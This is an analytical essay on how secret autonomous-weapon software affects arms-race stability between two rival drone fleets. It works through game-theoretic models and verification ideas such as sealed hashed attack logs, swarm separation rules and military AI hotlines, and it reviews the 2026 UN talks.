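Planners who can't see what a rival has may prepare for the worst. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

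The error helped start the American build-up, but the United States had produced more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after the error was corrected. Secrecy therefore can't be the whole explanation. The case is still discouraging for software, because a government can at least find and count missiles eventually.

Richardson's model can show how far governments can overrate each other before a stable race becomes a runaway. In the stable version, *a* and *b* are both 0.4. If each government believes that the other is *w* times as strong as it really is, both reactions grow by that factor, and their product becomes 0.16*w*². This exceeds the stability limit of 0.25 when *w* is greater than 1.25, so the race would become a runaway if each government overrated the other by more than 25 per cent. If each assumed that secret software had doubled the value of the other's drones, both fleets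 would eventually double about every 2.3 years.

Suspicion causes a runaway only if it grows with the visible force. If each government assumes that the other has a fixed 200 hidden drones, however many it can see, the suspicion acts like a bigger grievance, and the fleets level off at 1,800 instead of 1,000.

Secrecy can also calm a race if governments ignore what they can't see. In the runaway version, with *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.8, suppose half of each side's strength is in software that the other side ignores. Both *a* and *b* then halve, their product falls from 0.32 to 0.08, and the race settles. The north would build fewer drones, though it might be badly surprised in a war.

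#### The security dilemma

When one state arms to feel safer, its rival may feel less safe and arm too, which can leave both worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) applies the idea to military AI and argues that uncertainty about what a new technology can do makes the dilemma worse.

Secret software makes it harder to tell defensive drones from offensive ones. If the north bought drones only to protect its own ports, the south would see the same airframes as it would before an attack. Kallenborn argues that autonomy could favour either attack or defence. Cheap swarms may overwhelm air defences, but autonomy can also improve those defences. Unreliable weapons may favour the defender, who has more control over the surroundings and can use that control to confuse an attacker's software. If the south knew that northern drones worked well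 only near northern ports, it would have less reason to respond.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how a small amount of distrust can cause an arms race between governments that mostly don't want one. In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all types of player prefer that neither player arms, but will arm if they expect the other to. A small fraction will arm whatever happens, and neither player knows the other's type.

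In an invented example, 5 per cent of governments are committed to arming, and each percentage point in the chance that a rival arms leads another 1.2 per cent to arm. The initial 5 per cent chance leads another 6 per cent to arm, making 11 per cent. At an 11 per cent chance, 18 per cent arm, and after a few more steps every government does. If each point led only 0.8 per cent to arm, the process would stop with 25 per cent of governments arming.

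In this model, the players' intent is hidden, and the south's drone code wouldn't reveal it. But the model fits secret software in one respect. A government that sees a rival start building a warship can wait until then to order its own. It may never detect a software update, so it has to decide without knowing what its rival has done, as the players do. Baliga and Sjöström also find that if players committed to arming are rare enough, talk alone can bring the chance of a race close to zero.

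#### Uncertainty about the technology itself

In a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz distinguishes uncertainty about the range of things military AI could do from the opacity of its programming. Publishing the code would mainly reduce the opacity. If nobody yet knows what autonomous swarms can achieve, two governments with no secrets from each other could still disagree about how many drones they need.

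Secrecy could also weaken a government's confidence in its second-strike capability. A government that can't tell whether a rival's software could track its missile submarines may assume that the software can. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect such fears to encourage riskier uses of autonomy. But Horowitz has since pointed out that the added risks of AI could equally make decision-makers more careful about where they use it, and that arguments about instability tend to assume the worse response.

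#### Late information

Secret weapons also take longer to discover. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) models governments that react to past arms levels. It proves that delay alone can make a stable race unstable, so that arms levels swing up and down instead of settling. For the stable version, with both fatigues at 0.5 and both reactions at 0.4, the formula limits the delay to π(1 − 0.8)/(4 × 0.09), or about 1.75 years. The paper also corrects an earlier analysis that set the limit three times too high.

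This is a weak argument against secrecy, because the equations also delay each government's reaction to its own arms, and the north can count its own drones without spying. If only the news about the rival is late, the stable version settles however long the delay, because each side's fatigue (0.5) outweighs its reaction to the other (0.4).

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Critics of secrecy often recommend openness. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), for instance, calls for international transparency about the broad capabilities of autonomous weapons. In some models, however, knowing a rival's capabilities makes an arms race more dangerous.

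*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, the chance of a disaster that harms everyone is 1 − *s*. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

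Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2:

- If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions. Each has an even chance of winning anyway, and cutting safety wouldn't improve that chance by enough to justify the risk.
- If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. Weak teams gamble, but a weak team wins only if the other is even weaker.
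- If both know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is only 0.2 ahead takes a fifth of the possible precautions, because its rival could otherwise overtake it by cutting corners.

The average chance of disaster in each case follows from the model's formulas. The second row of the table halves both enmity and µ.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
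|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Sharing information about rivals raises the danger from 33 to 42 per cent in the first row but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent in the second. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that rivals should keep their capabilities secret from each other, although the danger is always lowest when they don't know their own.

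#### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, if two states have net performance *k*₁ and *k*₂ after subtracting safety, the first wins with probability

e^(*dk*₁) / (e^(*dk*₁) + e^(*dk*₂)),

where *d* is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two states are level and one gives up a tenth of the maximum safety effort. Its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent if *d* is 1, and to 73 per cent if *d* is 10.

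Revealing capabilities can reduce competition between states that discover they are far apart, but it can also lead states that discover they are close to cut corners on safety. The在second effect outweighs the first only when small leads matter a lot. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer until *d* reaches about 6. At that value, giving up a tenth of safety would raise an even chance of winning to about 65 per cent.

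Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | States close in capability | States far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: lower risk | The missile race of the 1950s: higher risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: higher risk | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

In the space race, President Eisenhower gave speed low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without setting off a race. These cases show the mechanism is plausible, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the model rather than test it. South Africa is an awkward example of a close race because its programme was never close to those of the superpowers.

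Full openness doesn't guarantee that a lagging state will hold back, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that know each other's capabilities. In this model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

#### What carries over to drones

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, capability is hidden and the danger is an accident caused by neglected safety. They fit a northern government that rushes a poorly tested swarm into service to get ahead of the south. They don't show whether either side will keep adding drones. The races they describe also have a defined end, unlike the drone purchases across the strait. Another difference is that the first swarm to malfunction would not necessarily harm everyone equally.

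Secret code may also put governments closer to the case in which nobody knows any side's capability, including their own. If a swarm's strength depends on how it interacts with an opponent its makers have never seen, they don't know their own capability very well. In these models that ignorance is reassuring, because both sides understand how little they know and become unwilling to gamble. A government that believes the hype Horowitz describes might be just as ignorant but feel sure that its swarm would win.

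### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Secrecy might even reduce the number of weapons a country builds. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may or may not have developed weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. The big power could be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

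Suppose the small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. It believes that 20 per cent of the big powers it might face are hawks, 50 per cent are opportunists and 30 per cent are doves. If inspectors publish the truth, an unarmed small power faces attack from hawks and opportunists and expects to lose 7 (70 per cent of 10), while an armed one faces attack only from hawks and expects to lose 1.2 (20 per cent of 6). Weapons therefore reduce its expected loss by 5.8.

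If nobody can see whether the small power is armed, its chance of being attacked is the same either way. If that doubt deters half of the opportunists, the chance of attack is 45 per cent, and weapons are worth only 1.8 (45 per cent of 4). If they cost 1.8, the small power has no reason to prefer having them, and it can arm just often enough to maintain the doubt. Under inspections, it would always try to arm.

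Ambiguity is risky because a big power can guess wrong about a rival's weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite evidence that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt for fear of encouraging an attack. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 anyway.

In the model, outsiders don't know whether the small power is armed or whether its leader is a "crazy" type who might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists. The model assumes that inspectors can determine with perfect reliability whether the small power is armed, but not which type of leader it has. No inspector could be as reliable when checking software that its owner can change within minutes.

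The reasoning could still apply to autonomy. If the north already suspects that the south's remotely piloted drones can fight on their own, the south gets some of the deterrent effect without building that software. But the big power in this model can only attack or hold back. A suspicious northern government could instead buy more drones, which is the response that matters most for arms-race stability. Those purchases might then cancel out the south's restraint, even though the south never built the autonomous weapons they were meant to counter.

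### Secret decision rules

These models hide a rival's capability or its intent. Secret code also hides a weapon's decision rules, which affect an arms race differently.

A government that doesn't know how its rival's weapons are programmed may have to buy more kinds of defence. Suppose the south's drones are programmed to attack either low over the water or from high above, and each kind of attack calls for a different $10 million defence. If the north knew which to expect, it would spend $10 million. Since it doesn't, it buys both, and the south sees it spend twice as much. In Richardson's terms, secrecy has raised the north's reaction to the same southern fleet, even though the north hasn't exaggerated the threat.

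If the south published its rules, the north could buy only one defence, but it could also design that defence to exploit those exact rules. Southern drones would then be worth less, and the south would have to rewrite their software or buy more of them. If the rewrite was quick, both fleets might stay the same size while the software changed faster. If retraining took years, the south would be more likely to buy more drones. Whether secret rules speed up the race therefore depends partly on whether guarding against every plausible rule costs more than replacing a rule the other side has learned to beat.

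## Can rivals reduce the uncertainty without publishing their code?

Reading a rival's code would help a military predict, though not fully, how their two swarms would interact, but militaries are unwilling to allow it. Altmann and Sauer judge that no state would open its weapon software to inspectors, and that a state that did could change the software back within minutes. Some governments are putting their refusal on record. On the final evening of UN expert talks in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that nobody should read the group's report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

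Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical, but inspectors of AI software have nothing comparable to measure. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

Agreements can sometimes survive without inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban provides for any checks. A state gains little by cheating on bullets, but Gubrud and Altmann expect that some autonomous weapons, especially swarms that can attack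 major weapon systems, would be valuable enough to tempt states to prepare them in secret.

### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspectors can't establish beforehand what a weapon will do, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards what it did. They designed their scheme for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones, so its purpose is to show that a person ordered each attack. Altmann and Sauer adopted the idea, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes it in more detail. It works as follows:

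1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A computer converts the record into a short code called a hash. The same record always produces the same hash, but changing a single bit produces a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
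3. A "glass box" at the station stores the hash and the time. The name is a play on "black box", because the design of the box is public.
4. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also stores the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes but not the records.
6. Months later, the inspectors can request the record of a particular attack, compute its hash and compare the result with the one they already hold.

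Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment, because it commits the state to one version of events before anyone asks to see the record. A common type of hash has 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ values. To replace an embarrassing record, a state would have to find an innocent one with the same hash. A computer that tried a trillion records a second would need about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years to find one.

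A matching hash therefore proves that the record hasn't changed since the station sealed it, but not that the record was true. A state could film an operator pressing a button that wasn't connected to anything. The box on the weapon makes this harder, because it must hold the station's code and a firing time later than the command. But an operator could press the button a second before the software fires on its own, and the times would still be in the right order. An operator who approved every target the software suggested, without looking, would also leave a perfect record.

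A state that seals short records needs to add a secret random number to each one before computing the hash. Otherwise, if a record contained only the place and time of a shot, a rival who obtained the hash could try every plausible place and time until one matched. An ordinary computer could test a million combinations in about a second. The full records that Gubrud and Altmann describe include video, which has far too much detail for anyone to guess. They argue that a leak of the inspectors' database would therefore reveal nothing useful, although the time stamps would still show when and how often a state's weapons had fired.

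Altmann suggests that inspectors check a random sample of attacks and any others that look suspicious, for instance because a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or because a swarm split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Suppose inspectors check a random 5 per cent of attacks and can always recognise an illegal one. A state that made 50 illegal attacks would have a 92 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92), but one that made only ten would have a 40 per cent chance.

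The scheme is weakest for drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before they attack, and that the station compute both hashes. The inspectors would then lose the independent record stored on the weapon, and the station would receive nothing if the enemy jammed the radio link. Altmann acknowledges that these weapons, and ways of cheating in general, need more study.

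#### What sealed logs could do for the strait

If the two swarms over the strait are allowed to fire on their own, there is no human command to prove, but the drones could still seal a log of their sensor readings and responses. After a clash, investigators with both logs could reconstruct the whole exchange, much as US regulators reconstructed the trading in the 2010 flash crash. Altmann suggests using sealed records as a confidence-building measure even before there is a treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

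Altmann expects a state to wait months before handing over a record, so that the information no longer matters to the fighting. To calm a crisis, the north would have to open the log of a disputed shot within hours, which might reveal how its sensors classify southern drones. Even then, the log would only explain an encounter that had already happened. Sealed logs can therefore help governments interpret the swarms' joint behaviour, but they don't make it much easier to predict.

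They are even less useful for judging an arms race. Inspectors would have a register of remotely operated weapons and evidence that people had controlled past attacks, but no evidence about an autonomous mode that a state was saving for war.

Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle, and the history of the treaty banning nuclear tests supports this. Verification was a major point of dispute when the US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999. The US National Academies then studied the technical problems in two reports, in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

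### Keeping the swarms apart

Two governments can also agree on how their weapons should behave near each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for warships and aircraft in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, after years of harassment and some collisions. The agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also required the two navies to meet every year to review how the rules were working. Neither navy had to explain how its weapons worked, because each could see whether the other was following the rules.

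Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. The 1972 agreement set no minimum distance, since captains can judge what "well clear" means. An agreement covering drones would need more exact rules, including a distance given as a number.

A simple rule could prevent one of the failures that coupling causes. In the earlier example of two swarms trying to hold a set gap, the error kept growing because both corrected it at the same moment. If the two governments agree that only the northern swarm corrects the gap, the error soon disappears. Ships and aircraft already follow similar right-of-way rules. The governments wouldn't need to show each other any code, and either could check by radar which swarm was correcting the gap.

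A fixed boundary would weaken the coupling further. Suppose the two governments draw a line down the middle of the strait and each keeps its drones at least five kilometres from it. Each swarm then responds to its own position on a map, not to the other swarm's movements, so a northern drone that swerves because of a motor fault doesn't make a southern one move. The ten-kilometre gap also gives officers more warning if one side attacks.

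Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, and to put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They thought it unlikely that any state with autonomous weapons would accept losing military capability. That objection is strong for wartime but weaker for peacetime patrols, since a government that keeps its swarm five kilometres from an agreed line can still send it across if war begins. A harder problem in many disputed waters is that the line looks like a border, and neither side may want to sign something that seems to concede territory.

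Rules that keep rival swarms apart may also fail once fighting starts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) contrasts the ban on blinding lasers, which has worked well so far, with attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, which failed to produce lasting restraint in war. Keeping swarms apart also gives each side fewer chances to learn how the other reacts, so their first real encounter might be in a war. Distance rules therefore reduce the danger from unpredictable joint behaviour mainly by postponing it, and they don't help either side judge the other's build-up.

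### Promising limits on behaviour

A government can promise that its software will stay within certain limits without revealing the rules the software follows within them. Suppose each side promises that its swarm will never move more than 0.9 times as far as the movement it is responding to. The product of the two response ratios is then at most 0.81, so a 100-metre disturbance shrinks to about 12 metres or less after ten rounds. The north doesn't need to know whether the south's ratio is 0.3 or 0.8. The limit has to apply to each swarm's total response, because many drones that each react weakly can together react too strongly.

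The governments would need a separate promise about shooting, since a small movement can still cross a firing threshold. The south might declare that its drones will never fire first at anything more than two kilometres from a southern ship. It could keep secret the exact threshold for firing inside that zone, which would give the north less to exploit than publishing all its rules would. The north could still exploit the promise, for example by keeping spy drones just outside the two-kilometre limit.

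Testing such a promise by observation would take a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that the south breaks its promise in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the north would need to observe about 3,000 encounters without a violation (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With weekly patrols, that would take 58 years. The two sides could instead stage 30 approaches a day for 100 days, but the south could leave its wartime mode switched off throughout, and later software updates could make the results obsolete.

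Hashes could help with software updates. If the south gave an intermediary a hash of its drone software, and a new one after every change, the north would know when its observations might be out of date. It wouldn't learn what had changed, and even a trivial correction would produce a new hash. The hash also wouldn't prove that the drones in the air were running the registered version.

A promise can be useful even if nobody can test it thoroughly. If a southern drone fires outside the declared zone, northern officials know that it has malfunctioned or that the south has broken its word. Without the promise, they would also have to consider that the drone might have been following its normal rules. But the promise only covers how the swarms behave when they meet, so the south could keep it while tripling its fleet.

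### Limits a government can set alone

A government can adopt some safeguards without waiting for its rival. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, states should limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, where it goes and how many attacks it makes on its own, and should be able to deactivate it in time. They should also ensure it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The draft is mainly about protecting civilians and complying with the laws of war, and it has no provision on encounters between two such weapons. Several of its limits would still make an encounter less dangerous. For example, the limit on learning would help prevent the chaotic behaviour that can arise when two systems continually adapt to each other.

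A cap on attacks limits the damage whatever software the other side is running. If the northern swarm can fire only two missiles before an officer has to approve more, and each missile has a 60 per cent chance of hitting, a mistaken attack destroys 1.2 drones on average, compared with 18 if the swarm fires 30 missiles. But if the other side really is attacking, the north loses drones while it waits for the officer's approval. A rival who learned about the cap could also send two cheap decoys ahead of the main attack to use up the two missiles.

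A swarm could also automatically pause its fire after a first exchange, while its owner watches whether the other side does the same. The pause has to last longer than a missile's flight. Otherwise, missiles that the other side launched before it stopped will look like a refusal to stop.

The safest limit is to require human approval for every shot, but some attacks arrive too quickly for that. As a compromise, Gubrud and Altmann suggest that defensive systems wait for a human decision until the last moment when an automatic response could still work. Suppose a ship detects a missile ten kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, and its defences need eight seconds to respond. The crew then has about 25 seconds to decide. If two swarms are 500 metres apart and closing at 100 metres a second, and the software needs two seconds to respond, their operators have only three. The compromise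 works much better when some other rule keeps the swarms apart.

All of these limits reduce the danger from the swarms' joint behaviour, but a rival can't see most of them. If southern officials don't know that the northern swarm is limited to two shots, they will plan for 30 and may buy more drones.

### Making restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival if it acquired AI far ahead of everyone else's. The paper is about powerful AI in general, but the same methods for reassuring rivals could apply to swarms.

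One method, which political scientists call tying hands, is for a rival to make a promise that it would suffer for breaking. The north might publicly pledge never to fire first over the strait, so that breaking the pledge would damage its reputation. Suppose an aggressive northern government would value a surprise attack as much as 50 drones and would consider the damage to its reputation as bad as losing 20. That government would make the pledge and then break it, so the south learns very little from the pledge. To rule this out, the damage would have to be worse than losing 50 drones.

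Patell and Guest describe two reasons why a promise may fail even if breaking it carries a large penalty. First, a penalty that is large enough to deter a state today may be too small once that state has become much stronger. If the north doubles the size of its swarm and a surprise attack becomes worth 100 drones, a penalty equivalent to 60 drones no longer deters it. Second, governments change. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that new leaders will abandon the pledge, the chance that it lasts five years is 59 per cent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With drones, a software update could have a similar effect without any change of government.

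The other method is to make the feared action difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The north could patrol the strait with unarmed drones and keep the armed ones on land. This would be unusually easy to check. Altmann notes that weapons need visible features such as bomb bays, guns or attachment points under the wings, and inspectors could confirm that an aircraft had none. Unarmed swarms could still interact unpredictably and collide, but they couldn't shoot each other down.

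However, Altmann counts around 40 countries that already have armed drones, and they are unlikely to give them up soon. The north would also lose the ability to respond immediately to a real attack. It would give up less than under a full ban, because its armed drones would be a short flight away, but their closeness also weakens the guarantee.

Patell and Guest argue that rivals are usually uncertain about both a state's capabilities and its intentions, so a promise that modestly increases their confidence may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose the south would strike first if it thought the chance of a northern surprise attack was above 20 per cent. A promise that lowered its estimate from 25 to 15 per cent would prevent the strike, even though the south would still distrust the north.

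### What observers could learn about a build-up

Some measures are better suited to judging an arms race. Altmann recommends that states exchange information about their remotely controlled weapons, as European states did for conventional forces after the Cold War. Those states provided photographs of each type of weapon and details such as a tank's weight and gun calibre. Altmann would add the size of uncrewed weapons, along with inspections of bases and visits to observe military exercises.

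Exchanging photographs and numbers would give the north a more reliable count of southern drones, but would not show how good their software was. Exercises could reveal more. If 200 southern drones did in an exercise what had taken 400 the year before, northern observers would have evidence of an upgrade that satellites would miss. But the south could mislead them by having its drones perform badly on purpose, or by staging an easy exercise to look stronger than it was.

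Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. Rivals could therefore watch test ranges. Better simulators may weaken this argument, since a state that does more of its testing on computers needs fewer field tests that others can see.

These measures would narrow the range of possible southern strengths in a model such as Richardson's. Several years of exchanges would also help the north estimate how strongly the south reacts to northern purchases. The measures would be much less useful for predicting an encounter, because an exercise shows how a swarm behaves against opponents its own side chose.

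### Hotlines for accidents

Governments may also want to talk after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set out possible steps for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since October 2019. The dialogue had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

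Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that officials could use it to tell the other side that an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before anyone treated it as a deliberate attack. Jiang was mainly concerned about automated cyber exchanges, in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A clash between drones could cause the same confusion.

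Sisson and Jiang also proposed limits on what AI may do without a person. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang called for banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, both governments could promise to keep humans in control while allowing their weapons very different amounts of freedom.

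The record of hotlines between the United States and China is discouraging. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after US and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan island in 2001. China also left the defence link unused during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. A government may refuse to answer to show its anger, and it is most likely to be angry after an incident.

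In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI incidents instead of relying on emergency calls. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which US and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. Officials who already know each other and have agreed on what counts as an incident would have less to work out during a crisis.

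Even if a call goes through, the other side may not believe it. Suppose southern officials think there is an even chance that a northern shot was accidental. The northern government would call it an accident whether or not it had ordered the shot, so the call alone doesn't change the odds. A sealed log could change them. Suppose an honest government can produce a convincing log 95 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one only 10 per cent of the time because it would have had to prepare a false record in advance. If the north produces such a log, the chance that the shot was accidental rises from 50 to about 90 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90).

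A hotline is useful in the hours after two swarms have fired on each other, when governments decide whether to respond with a larger force. It could not interrupt the exchange itself, which might be over before anyone could make a call. Governments also learn nothing from a hotline about the balance of an arms race, although a regular dialogue might eventually cover that subject.

### Where the talks stand

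The US and Chinese governments have moved towards a channel for AI incidents but have not publicly agreed on how it would work. In September 2026, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, the two sides proposed that their presidents discuss a notification system. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the system could include warnings when an autonomous system did something the other country might mistake for an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials then announced plans for an incident line, but the summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement.

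In November 2024, the two countries' leaders endorsed the principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times. That principle doesn't cover a clash between drones, and without the shared definition that Jiang wants, each government could decide for itself what counts as control.

The main multilateral talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a report setting out elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The text defines such weapons, and 128 countries agreed to it in a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Days later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion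 of important paragraphs, while Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for any new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Some of the earlier draft would have been relevant to rival swarms. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also defended a ban on using them where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. A strict reading of that ban might cover some encounters between swarms, such as one over a crowded harbour where stray missiles could hit civilians, but the ban would be harder to apply to a fight over empty water.

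The full review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross committee called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

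Those talks are mostly about the laws of war and the protection of civilians. Two governments that wanted right-of-way rules for their swarms, or sealed logs of the swarms' encounters, could agree on them without waiting for the other members of the convention.
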